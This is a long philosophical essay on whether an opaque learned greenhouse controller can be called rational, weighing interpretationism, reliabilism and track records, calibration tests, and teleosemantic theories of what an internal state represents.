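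In the controller's earlier example, opening the vent was worth 10 on a day that needed it and −5 on a day that did not. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected value was 7. The new degrees of belief are 9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2 and 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8. The new rule still multiplies each degree of belief by the value of the outcome, but then subtracts that value once. The total for opening is (8.2 × 10 − 10) + (2.8 × −5 + 5) = 72 − 9 = 63, which is nine times the old figure. Keeping the vent shut still scores 0. Every other comparison also comes out as it did before, so no choice could show which set of beliefs the controller has.

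*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that there is only one set of beliefs, written on two scales. We could measure lengths so that the number for a whole rod is the product of the numbers for its parts. Physicists would have to rewrite their laws to match, but the rods would be the same. Similarly, 0.8 and 8.2 describe the same belief once each is paired with its own rule.

The same draft considers another alternative that can't be dismissed in this way. Suppose the controller thinks that ventilation is equally likely to be needed or not, but cares more about what happens on days that need it. Opening is then worth 16 to it on those days and −2 on the others, so the expected value is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × −2, which is again 7. If the values of all other outcomes are adjusted in the same proportions, its preferences always match the first controller's, even though its beliefs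 differ. If the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the day needs ventilation, only the first controller believes what the evidence supports. An interpreter who sees only choices can't tell which controller it is, and so can't tell whether its beliefs are reasonable.

### The relabelling objection

The main objection to the second position is more general. It is that the roles of internal states fix how the states relate to one another, but many different assignments of content preserve those relations. The mathematician Max Newman made an early version of this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if we know only that some relation arranges things in a certain pattern, we know almost nothing except how many things there are, because we can arrange any collection of the right size in that pattern.

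Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". If the linguist adjusts the translations of other expressions, such as "is the same as", either translation can fit everything the speaker says.

Hilary Putnam showed how to build such alternative readings systematically. Suppose a greenhouse has three benches, and only the first is damp. A system has a name for each bench and a symbol D, which it applies to the first name but not the other two. On the obvious reading, the names refer to benches 1, 2 and 3, and D means "damp". On a second reading, the names refer to benches 2, 3 and 1, and D means "next in order after a damp bench", with bench 1 counted as next after bench 3. The first name now refers to bench 2, which comes after a damp bench, so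 D is still true of it and still false of the other two. Every sentence keeps its truth value and every inference still works, but no name refers to the bench it referred to before.

An engineer could make an even simpler change to the controller by replacing P with a bit P* that is true exactly when P would have been false. The engineer would then change the rule so that the vent opens when P* and Q are both false.

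| P | P* | Q | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | Open |
| True | False | True | Shut |
| False | True | False | Shut |
| False | True | True | Shut |

The vent behaves as before every day. Suppose P* is false on every humid day and true on every dry one. If P* stands for the claim that the air is dry, it is always correct. If it stands for the claim that the air is humid, it is always mistaken, and the controller opens the vent only when it wrongly believes that the air is dry. Both readings fit the table. The controller looks sensible on the first and absurd on the second, but the rule doesn't determine which is right.

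The problem arises even for "and", the best case for conceptual role semantics. The original rule is "open if P and not Q". If we swap true and false in P (giving P*), in Q (giving Q*) and in the signal to the vent, the rule becomes "keep shut if P* or not Q*". The same physical circuit could implement either rule, depending on whether the engineer reads a high voltage as "true" or "false". Harman's definition of "and" avoids this problem only if something else determines which thoughts the thinker accepts.

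### Three ways to answer it

Lewis's answer was that some properties are more natural than others, and that the better interpretation assigns the more natural ones. Damp things resemble one another in a way that things "next in order after a damp bench" do not. This is a good reason to reject Putnam's reading of D. It doesn't help with P*, because "humid" and "dry" are equally natural. It also doesn't help us decide between humid air, a high sensor reading and watering, which coincide in the training data and are all fairly natural. It may mislead people who study learned systems, since training can produce a state that follows a quantity no human would think of naming.

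Another answer is to count a state's relations to the world as part of its role. Harman insists that a concept's role involves relations to things outside the thinker, including things in the past and future. Part of having a concept of green, for instance, is using it to keep track of objects and recognise unripe fruit. Block calls such roles "long-arm", in contrast to "short-arm" roles, which are limited to what happens inside the body. If humid air makes P* false and opening the vent dries the air, it is far more reasonable to read P* as being about dryness than as a persistent mistake. The three benches also stop being interchangeable once a sensor on each one sets a separate state.

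Putnam expected this answer and argued that any theory linking words to things by causes uses the word "cause", which an interpreter can reinterpret like any other. But the theory says that reference depends on the causes themselves. For example, a wire from a sensor carries its signal however anyone interprets the word "cause".

The more serious problem with long-arm roles is that they are incompatible with the original view that what a state does *inside* the system is enough. Some philosophers accept this and divide meaning into two factors, an internal role and an external referent. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, the watery stuff on another planet isn't H₂O. On the two-factor view, "water" has the same internal role on both planets but a different referent. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds the factors together, and why no sentence could have the inferential role of "water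 is greenish" while being true if and only if 3 is prime. Block replies that nothing in conceptual role semantics rules this out, and that everyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces the question. That may be fair, but Block thereby concedes that internal role doesn't determine what would make a state true.

On the last answer, the roles leave content open, but this doesn't matter for rationality. P and P*, each with its own rule, are like 0.8 and 8.2 with theirs. They share a structure, and the controller's rationality depends on that structure. This is probably the best defence of Sawin's verdict on the second AI. The examples of RMS and the bookmaker support it, since we can criticise a groundless conclusion or a losing set of prices without choosing between interpretations.

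This view doesn't cover everything we mean by rationality. The controller with a probability of 0.8 and the one with a probability of 0.5 make the same choices, but they don't respond equally well to the evidence. Someone who looks inside might find separate parts for likelihood and value, and could then tell the controllers apart by their structure. But to say that the evidence supports 0.8, they would still need to know what event or claim that probability is about.

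### The circle

Another problem with interpretationism is that if we choose the contents of a system's states to make it rational, we can't then discover that it is rational. A rule based on two bits determines whether the vent opens in each of four cases, so there are 16 possible rules. Some set of beliefs and desires makes each of them sensible. For example, we could interpret a controller that does the opposite of the grower's as wanting mould. An interpreter with enough freedom would call a controller rational even if its rule were chosen at random.

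An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails Savage's conditions, and no assignment of probabilities and values fits its preferences. But an interpreter can remove the cycle by describing the options more finely, treating "A when the alternative was B" as different from "A when the alternative was C". To call the agent irrational, we have to say which differences between options a reasonable agent could care about, and we can't get that from Savage's theorem.

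*Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, a paper on an earlier result by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, criticizes decision theorists for seldom separating the problem of justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like from the problem of measuring an agent's beliefs and desires. The interpretationist circle comes from using one procedure for both. Kirsh discusses the related worry that different observers can interpret a system differently, with no standard for deciding between their interpretations. He answers that knowledge is real if it is robust, and that states of knowledge may be as robust as any states in science.

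The grower can partly avoid the circularity by limiting the interpreter's freedom. The grower could fix the goals in advance as preventing mould and saving heat, then let the interpreter choose meanings for P and Q using only the first 500 days. If those meanings make sense of the choices on 480 of the next 500 days, the interpretation has passed a test it could have failed. If they make sense of only 260, the interpreter can't change what P means to make the controller look rational.

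## The view that a good enough track record is enough

The grower could avoid the interpretationist's circle by not interpreting P and Q. The controller chose correctly on 940 of 1,000 days, and according to the third position, a record like that is enough reason to rely on it, or even to call it rational. This position resembles **reliabilism**, a well-developed view in the theory of knowledge.

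Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave reliabilism its classic form. He argued that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, all often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance.

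Good reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman requires only that reasoning usually reach true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. For the conclusion to be justified, the starting beliefs must be justified too.

On this theory, the believer need not know that the process is reliable. Goldman gives the example of someone who once had excellent evidence for a belief but has since forgotten that evidence. The belief is still justified, though the person could no longer defend it. Goldman also thinks animals and young children can have justified beliefs, even though they have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from.

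Goldman leaves open whether a process's reliability depends on how often it actually succeeds or on how often it would succeed in realistic situations, including ones that may never arise. The two rates can differ for the controller, because fog never drifted into this greenhouse but easily could have.

### Whose belief the record supports

Goldman's theory is about beliefs. In the greenhouse, the relevant belief could be either whatever P marks as true or the grower's belief that the controller will choose well today.

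The figure of 940 doesn't show how often P is true, because the grower counted good choices, not true states. The relabelled bit P* could be always correct or always mistaken without affecting the vent. The grower's own belief is different, because the grower knows what it means and checks every evening whether it is true.

Computational reliabilism is a theory about this second kind of belief. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which involve far more steps than anyone could check. In their view, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. The researcher need not follow the computation but, in a departure from Goldman, must be able to give reasons for trusting the methods used to establish that the simulation is reliable. A history of successes and failures is only one of the four sources of such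 trust they describe. The others are tests of the program against its mathematics and against the world, agreement between differently built models, and expert knowledge.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) state the current version of this view in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. On their account, a person is justified in accepting a system's output as adequate for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. A system is reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it. Past results are evidence of reliability but don't amount to it.

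Durán (2025), whose reliabilist account of algorithms is the best developed, also writes in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He looks for technical performance, a sound basis in the relevant science, and scrutiny by the communities affected. He rejects a program that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent, because no knowledge about crime went into it.

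The theory also involves looking inside the controller, even though Durán presents it as an alternative to inspecting an algorithm's internal workings. Ferrario and colleagues' signs of reliability include whether the features a system uses are relevant to the task, and whether its output targets the right quantity instead of a poorly chosen proxy. To check the relevance of the greenhouse controller's features, someone would have to find out whether P follows the air or yesterday's watering.

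*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) raises two other problems. The first is that a belief depends on its holder as well as on the machine. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one person and an unreliable way for another.

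The second problem they raise is that the theory sets no threshold for "reliable". They argue that the threshold should depend on what is at stake. In the greenhouse example, opening the vent was worth 10 on days when it was needed and −5 on other days. If the controller's signal to open is right 94 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 5 = 9.1 on average. If a wrong opening would instead kill seedlings worth 490, following the same signal is worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 490 = −20 on average, so the grower should ignore it.

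### How much luck can explain

The deleted commenter worried that a successful AI might only have been "incredibly lucky". We can partly address this by calculating how likely chance alone is to produce the same record. Suppose the grower had tested the controller for 20 days and it had been right every time. Flipping a coin each day to choose between open and shut would match that record with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

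Luck is a more likely explanation than this suggests, because training searches through many rules and keeps one that fits. Suppose it tried a million rules, each no better than its own series of coin flips. The chance that any one rule gets at least one day wrong is 1 − 1/1,048,576. The chance that all of them do is that number to the power of one million, or about 0.39. So there is about a 61 per cent chance that at least one useless rule gets all 20 days right. That rule would still have only a 50 per cent chance of being right on day 21.

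Real training adjusts one set of numbers little by little rather than trying independent random rules. Similar settings of those numbers behave alike, so a million settings amount to fewer than a million separate tries. But a large network has far more than a million possible settings.

Testing on new days removes the difficulty. Once training has finished, only one rule is left to test, and a useless one again has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 new days right. The grower's 1,000 test days came after training, and the chance that coin flips would get at least 940 of them right is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁸.

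That rules out a coin toss, but a very simple rule could do as well. If only 60 of the 1,000 days had called for an open vent, a vent that never opened would also have scored 940. The controller has to score higher than it would by always doing the same thing before the grower gives it any credit.

### From 940 days to the days ahead

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 connects the observed rate of success with the true one. For n independent trials, it limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

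P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

To get 95 per cent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05. With n = 1,000, this gives t = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. The range for the controller's true success rate is therefore 94 per cent plus or minus about 4.3 points, or 89.7 to 98.3 per cent. Having 95 per cent confidence means that if many growers ran such tests, at least 95 per cent of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate.

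The usual approximation for yes-or-no results gives a margin of about 1.5 points here. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any true rate and any number of trials. Halving Hoeffding's margin would take 4,000 days, nearly 11 years.

The calculation assumes that the days are independent, but weather comes in spells. If the 1,000 days were 200 independent five-day spells, and every day in a spell had the same outcome, the margin would be 9.6 points.

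It also assumes that the grower chose the controller before the test. If the grower tested 50 controllers on the same days and kept the best, the search problem arises again on a smaller scale. A margin that holds for all 50 at once is about 6.2 points.

Finally, it assumes that the test days come from the same mix of conditions as the days of use. The grower can check the first two assumptions from the test itself, by looking for runs of similar days and remembering how many controllers were tried, but can't check this one that way because it depends on future conditions.

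### Days unlike the test days

Suppose the controller moves to the coastal greenhouse, with its 60 foggy days a year, and still gets 94 per cent of the other 305 days right. If P follows the air or the sensor reading, it scores about 95 per cent for the year. If P follows watering, it gets every foggy day wrong and scores about 79 per cent, far below the range just calculated. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the move broke the conditions the inequality assumes.

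Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe a common pattern in which models achieve impressive accuracy under training conditions and then fail in use. Older software can fail in the same way. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5. Its guidance software came partly from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 flew differently, and a number for its horizontal speed grew too large for the space the program had set aside. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

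In the original greenhouse, if the test days were independent and none of the 1,000 was foggy, the grower can be 95 per cent confident that fog comes on fewer than 0.3 per cent of days, or about one day a year. A controller that always gets foggy days wrong would therefore lose little accuracy, but the grower could still lose the crop if a single foggy day with the vent shut were enough to spread disease through it.

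Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argues against reliabilism by pointing to rare but serious errors. A program that identifies suspects from their faces may almost always be right, but one egregious misidentification can be reason to stop calling it reliable, even though its accuracy rate hardly changes. Durán replies that it matters whether the error was random, and he proposes running the program again under similar conditions to find out. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the program probably has a systematic fault.

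This is a useful test, but the controller's rule contains no randomness, so the controller would repeat any mistake if given exactly the same inputs. The grower would learn more by changing one condition at a time, though that would be an intervention rather than a longer track record.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning systems in the 1990s, shows how general the problem is. Suppose there are four kinds of day, and the training data contain only two of them. For each of the other two, the right choice might be open or shut, so four possible greenhouses fit the data. Whatever a trained controller does on the two unseen kinds, it gets both right in one of these greenhouses, one right in two of them and neither right in the last. It averages 50 per cent, as does every other controller, including one that flips a coin on unseen kinds of day.

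Something other than the data has to favour one of the four greenhouses. Nobody thinks they are all equally likely, and the theorem gives no reason to think so. The grower, for instance, knows that humid air causes mould whether the humidity comes from watering or from fog, so opening on a foggy day is right. But to predict from this whether the controller will succeed, the grower also needs to know whether fog makes P true.

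### Which record counts

Even among days like the test days, the controller has more than one record. Suppose the 1,000 days break down as follows:

| Days | Number | Correct | Rate | Hoeffding margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | 4.3 points |
| Winter | 200 | 152 | 76% | 9.6 points |
| Winter, door left open | 10 | 3 | 30% | 43 points |

Today is a winter day and someone has left the door open. The controller's choice today belongs to all three groups, so its reliability might be 94, 76 or 30 per cent. The grower could narrow the group further, until it contains only today's choice and the rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

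A process is reliable or unreliable only as a type of process, and the process behind each belief belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Goldman raised it himself in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* contrasts global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, with local reliability, which covers situations linked to the one in question. Whether the controller counts as reliable today may depend on which kind of reliability we mean.

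Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant processes should work on beliefs with any content. This would exclude a rule of believing whatever the Pope asserts. Goldman didn't want to count beliefs formed that way as justified, even if the Pope were infallible. But the requirement would also exclude "open if P and not Q", which applies only to two particular states. We would then have to judge the controller by something broader, such as the record of all controllers trained on greenhouse data. That record could be much worse than 94 per cent, and using it would ignore what the grower learned from testing this controller.

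Statisticians face a similar choice. A narrow group resembles today more closely, but it contains fewer days, so its rate is less certain. With ten days, the true rate could be anything up to about 73 per cent. A sensible compromise is to divide the days only by the features that affect success, but we don't know which features those are. The grower should separate foggy days from watered ones if P follows watering, or separate out the days after a sensor fault if P follows the sensor. Once failures have occurred, the record can help to suggest a grouping, but it can't reveal one that would matter only on days that haven't happened yet.

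The same problem arises when people and machines disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor whose judgement conflicts with a system's recommendation. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but the paper finds that the theory as it stands is not enough to resolve such conflicts. If the greenhouse controller were right on 94 per cent of all days and the grower on 85 per cent, that wouldn't be a good reason for the grower to defer on the first foggy morning.

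### Passing a test without knowing anything

Many systems give probabilities instead of choices, and people often test such systems by checking their **calibration**. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 70 per cent, about 20 per cent of the days when it is 20 per cent, and so on. It seems that only a forecaster who understands the weather could manage this.

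Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who picks some forecasts at random can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster uses no randomness, Nature can win by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and keeping it dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one.

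In a simplified method, the forecaster uses only ten forecasts: 5 per cent, 15 per cent, and so on up to 95 per cent. Each forecast is acceptable if the actual frequency of rain is within five points of it. For example, 35 per cent is acceptable if it rains on 30 to 40 per cent of the days with that forecast.

1. For each forecast, keep a tally of how many rainy days there have been above the top of its band or below the bottom.
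2. If the tally for some forecast is zero, announce that forecast.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. There must be such a pair, because the 5 per cent forecast can't have had too little rain and the 95 per cent forecast can't have had too much.
4. Choose between the two at random, giving each a probability in proportion to the *other* one's tally.

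Suppose it has rained on 20 of the 40 days with a forecast of 35 per cent. The top of that band is 40 per cent, or 16 days, so it has rained on 4 days too many. It has also rained on 12 of the 50 days with a forecast of 45 per cent. The bottom of that band is also 40 per cent, or 20 days, so it has rained on 8 days too few. The forecaster therefore announces 35 per cent with probability 8/12 and 45 per cent with probability 4/12.

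This works because the sum of the squares of the two tallies, now 4² + 8² = 80, is expected to hardly grow, whatever the weather. If it rains tomorrow, either the first tally rises to 4.6, because the forecaster announced 35 per cent, or the second falls to 7.4, because the forecaster announced 45. The expected sum of squares is then 80.36. If it stays dry, it is 80.16. Over all ten forecasts, the sum grows by at most 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days it should be no more than about 10,000, so a typical tally is at most about 100 days, or 1 per cent of the total. The errors become a smaller share of all the days as time goes on.

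The forecaster has learned to balance its own books and knows nothing about clouds or pressure.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result to countably many calibration tests, which a forecaster who knows them in advance can pass all at once. Alvaro Sandroni's more general argument covers any test of fixed length that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing. If an ignorant forecaster were told how the weather would be generated, including any randomness, they could work out the true probabilities and pass with at least the same chance. Treating the test as a game against Nature, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do just as well without being told, by randomising their forecasts in the right way. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests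 of unlimited length, provided that the decision to fail a forecaster depends only on the forecasts and weather up to that point.

Olszewski and Sandroni also constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. The forecaster must provide a complete theory in advance, with a probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that never occur. But the test may need unlimited data, so no grower could finish it. It is more practical to compare two forecasters by which one gave the actual weather a higher probability. If one of them knows the true probabilities, an ignorant rival can't reliably win.

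A tester can also reward forecasts that separate wet days from dry ones. Suppose it rains on 400 of 1,000 days. Someone who always announces a 40 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who announces 100 per cent before every wet day and 0 per cent before every dry one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.

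These results don't undermine the controller's 940 good days. If a fair coin decided each day whether the vent should be open, any controller would be right about half the time, so no strategy can guarantee 94 per cent accuracy. But when a system reports probabilities, good calibration alone is weak evidence that it has learned anything about the world.

### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that a belief can come from a reliable process and still be irrational. He imagines Norman, a clairvoyant who is completely reliable on certain subjects but has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his own possession of it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance. BonJour argues that Norman is irrational to hold it, since from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch. *The Adequacy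 of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz 2006) counts this objection among the three most important problems for Goldman's theory.

Goldman had already dealt with a similar case. Jones's parents tell him that his memories of being seven are false. They are lying, and the memories are accurate, but Jones has every reason to trust them. Goldman agrees that Jones isn't justified in continuing to believe the memories, so he adds the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available, such as properly weighing the evidence, that would have led him to give up the belief.

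This works for Jones, who has evidence against his memories. At first sight, Norman has no evidence against his clairvoyance. Goldman later replied that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it before. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much we can expect Norman to work out for himself.

Another reply explains why BonJour's verdict seems right without accepting it. Goldman considers a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He suggests that we still call wishful beliefs unjustified because we judge them by the processes we *believe* to be reliable. We don't believe in clairvoyance either, so on this account we would call Norman's belief unjustified too. This fits our reactions, but it weakens reliabilism as a defence of opaque systems, because whether a belief counts as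 justified would then depend on what people think of the process that produced it, and people disagree about learned systems.

The grower is in a better position than Norman. Suppose Norman had written down 1,000 such beliefs, checked each one and found 940 correct. He would have an ordinary reason to trust the next one, and BonJour's complaint would no longer apply. The grower's notebook is this kind of record. The controller has no such record, because nothing in P or Q tracks how often the controller has been right. If rationality requires the controller to have a reason for trusting its own states, the grower's notebook can't supply that reason. But this requirement would also rule out the animals and young children whom Goldman wanted to include.

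### Correlation without representation

Reliabilism seems to require that beliefs can be true, which is a problem if P might have no content. In *Knowledge without Truth* (*Philosophical Studies*, 1989), Tolliver tries to remove this requirement. He was responding to philosophers such as Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich, who doubted that psychology needs states with content. Tolliver argues that even if they are right, people can still have knowledge, because knowledge needs a lawful correlation between an inner state and the world but doesn't need representation.

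A reliability theory uses truth both to measure how reliable a belief is and to determine which part of the world the belief has to be reliable about. Tolliver uses the control of behaviour, instead of truth, for the second purpose. He describes a man who searches a room, goes to a desk, takes a shopping list out of a book and leaves. One inner state keeps the search going and another ends it. When everything is working properly, the second state is about whatever the first was directed at.

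However, a search can end without success. Suppose Sally wants a Dos Equis but finds only a Miller Lite and settles for that. Her desire stops driving her behaviour even though she didn't get what she wanted. Tolliver therefore asks what *tends* to end the desire when a good plan is under way and the system is responding properly to its surroundings. The object of the desire is what all such cases have in common.

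Tolliver then defines what makes an inner state perceptual knowledge that a thing has some feature. The state must have that fact as its object and be caused by it. The system must give the state the right weight in controlling behaviour, in a way that wouldn't change if more information were available. The state must also carry as much information about the fact as the fact itself contains. Here, one event carries information about another just by changing its probability, as a newspaper listing changes the probability that a film starts at eight. He also offers weaker versions, in which the amount of information required depends on the stakes or knowledge comes in degrees.

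One objection is that Tolliver's account reintroduces reference, since an "object" looks very much like a referent. He replies that he only needs to show that knowledge doesn't depend on a theory of content. He would welcome such a theory if his account provided one, but he thinks it might not, because different kinds of behaviour could require different accounts of control that don't combine into a single theory of reference.

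If Tolliver succeeds, the controller could know something about the greenhouse even if P doesn't represent anything. But this wouldn't show that a track record is enough. His definition requires a particular state to depend on a particular fact, and to affect behaviour because of it. This requirement is close to demonstrated correspondence, and the 940 good days don't show that the controller meets it.

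### What a record licenses

For planning, the grower mainly needs a lower limit on the success rate. If only overestimates of that rate matter, Hoeffding's margin shrinks to 3.9 points. The grower can then claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that this controller, left unchanged, will choose correctly at least 90 per cent of the time on days drawn from the same mix as the test days. This is a long-run rate, so the chance of a correct choice may be different on a day that the grower already knows is unusual. If the grower can tolerate one wrong choice in ten, and no single mistake would be disastrous, the grower is justified in relying on the controller without knowing what P means.

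With a daily log of P and Q, the grower could also check whether opening or shutting the vent had worked better for each of the four combinations. If the controller's rule picks the better choice for all four, no other fixed rule based on those two bits would have done better on the test days. That is evidence that the controller uses P and Q well for the grower's purposes, but not that P or Q responds properly to evidence.

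Whether this makes the controller rational depends on what we mean by "rational". Nobody would call the sealed watch rational, even though its owner could rely on it completely and it had a better record than the controller, agreeing with the time signal every day for a year.

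## The view that training and use give a state its referent, known or not

A watchmaker built the hands of the sealed watch to show the time of day, so if they run five minutes slow they are wrong, even if nobody notices. Nobody built P to show anything, but on the fourth position training and use gave P its referent, as the watchmaker gave the hands theirs.

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that a state must meet to stand for something, but Shea (2018) admits in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that they have not agreed on an answer. A state can meet any of the conditions below without anyone knowing that it does. To compare them, suppose again that the grower has traced the wiring and found that P becomes true exactly when the humidity sensor reads above 80 per cent. P might still be about the reading, the air that raised it, or the watering that made the air humid.

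### Information and the disjunction problem

The crudest condition is that a state stands for whatever causes it. It fails for the reason already seen with the frog, whose state would mean "fly or bee" and so could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after Fodor. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who mistakes a small fox for a cat. Under this condition, her belief would have to be about "a cat or a small fox".

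Dretske used a stricter relation. A state indicates a condition if the condition obtains and has probability 1 given the state and normal background circumstances. As long as the sensor works and there is no fog, P indicates a high reading, humid air and watering. But a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't obtain, so indication alone doesn't allow a state to be mistaken. Dretske's first solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is that a state represents what it carries information about at the end of the learning period, so later uses can be mistaken.

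Fodor objected that a fox would have fooled the learner during the lessons too. Likewise, if the sensor had stuck during training, P would have come on. But the correction afterwards might have differed. If the training signal came from someone who judged the air, it would have penalised opening the vent. So we should ask what the signal would have penalised as well as what would have triggered P.

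Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions. He then found a difficulty with this in some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured both, because the magnets indicate the sediment by indicating the direction of the field. P indicates humid air by indicating a high reading, so the same doubt applies to its function.

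Dretske answered by requiring a capacity for learning. If a creature can keep finding new ways to detect the same distant condition, no fixed list of nearby signals exists for its state to stand for instead. A controller with one sensor and no further training would not meet this requirement, but one that could learn to set P from the sensor, from droplets on the glass and from further cues would. Philosophers dispute whether meeting the requirement settles what P refers to.

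### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan looks instead at how a system uses a state. In her theory, a producer makes the state and a consumer acts on it. The state stands for the condition that had to hold for consumers to do their job in the way that explains why they still exist. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies this to monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The eagle alarm is about eagles because looking up helps a monkey survive when there is an eagle. Many of the calls could be false alarms, as long as enough were right for the response to help monkeys survive. Dretske's condition is far more demanding because it requires a probability of 1.

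In the greenhouse, the sensor and the wiring up to P are the producer, and the decision rule and the vent motor are the consumer. If training rewarded the controller for preventing mould, it succeeded by letting humid air out. A high reading in dry air would not have helped, and watering mattered only through its effect on the air, so P stands for humid air.

Karen Neander reaches the same answer by asking instead what evolution or training selected the system to respond to. Selection may favour responding to both a distant condition and a nearer signal. If responding to the signal was a means of responding to the distant condition, the state stands for that condition. The controller responds to the reading as a means of responding to the air, so P is about the air.

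The two theories give the frog's state different referents. Millikan's implies that the state stands for food, because only food explains why snapping kept frogs alive. Neander's implies that it stands for something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value and evolution can't have selected a sensitivity that no frog had. Other philosophers think the content is "fly". Daniel Dennett thinks that the content is indeterminate and that this does no harm, and a more recent defence compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness.

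P raises a similar problem. Suppose the grower sprays a fungicide, so that humid air can no longer cause mould, and P comes on the next humid day. P is correct if it stands for humid air, as Neander's theory implies, and mistaken if it stands for a risk of mould, as Millikan's may imply. The theories therefore leave P's referent unsettled, but with fewer candidates than we started with, because both exclude the sensor reading and, given this training, the watering.

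### Feedback and structure

Shea combines selection with the internal mechanism. On his account, a system has representations if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances.
2. Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome.
3. The system produces the outcome by using internal states that bear a useful relation to the world.

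A state then stands for the thing whose relation to it is needed to explain how the system achieved the outcome. P again stands for humid air if feedback stabilised the habit of opening the vent when the air needed drying.

The first condition might exclude the controller. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the condition, while one that also responds to light barely meets it. A controller that opens the vent for only one pattern of input would fail for the same reason as the first plant, so its P would represent nothing. A controller that draws on several sensors is more likely to meet the condition.

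The useful relation can be a correlation, as with P, or a **structural correspondence**, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other. In some models of route-planning, rats use this pattern to find short routes. Unlike a single bit, which has no such pattern, a large network can have many.

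Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. If P meets his conditions, it has content, but it doesn't follow that the controller believes anything.

### Success as the measure of truth

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that useful action determines what a belief is about. He imagined a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the chicken believes that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed this idea into **success semantics**, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the agent's desires.

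The controller has no obvious desires, so we have to use the goal of its training instead. Opening the vent then succeeds exactly when the day needs ventilation. But this condition belongs to the combination of P true and Q false. For people, Papineau proposes finding what a belief contributes by comparing different sets of beliefs that include it, but two bits give us little to compare. We can split the condition neatly between the bits if P follows humidity and Q follows freezing weather. In the controller whose bits match the need for ventilation only as a pair, there may be no way to split it, in which case P has no content on its own.

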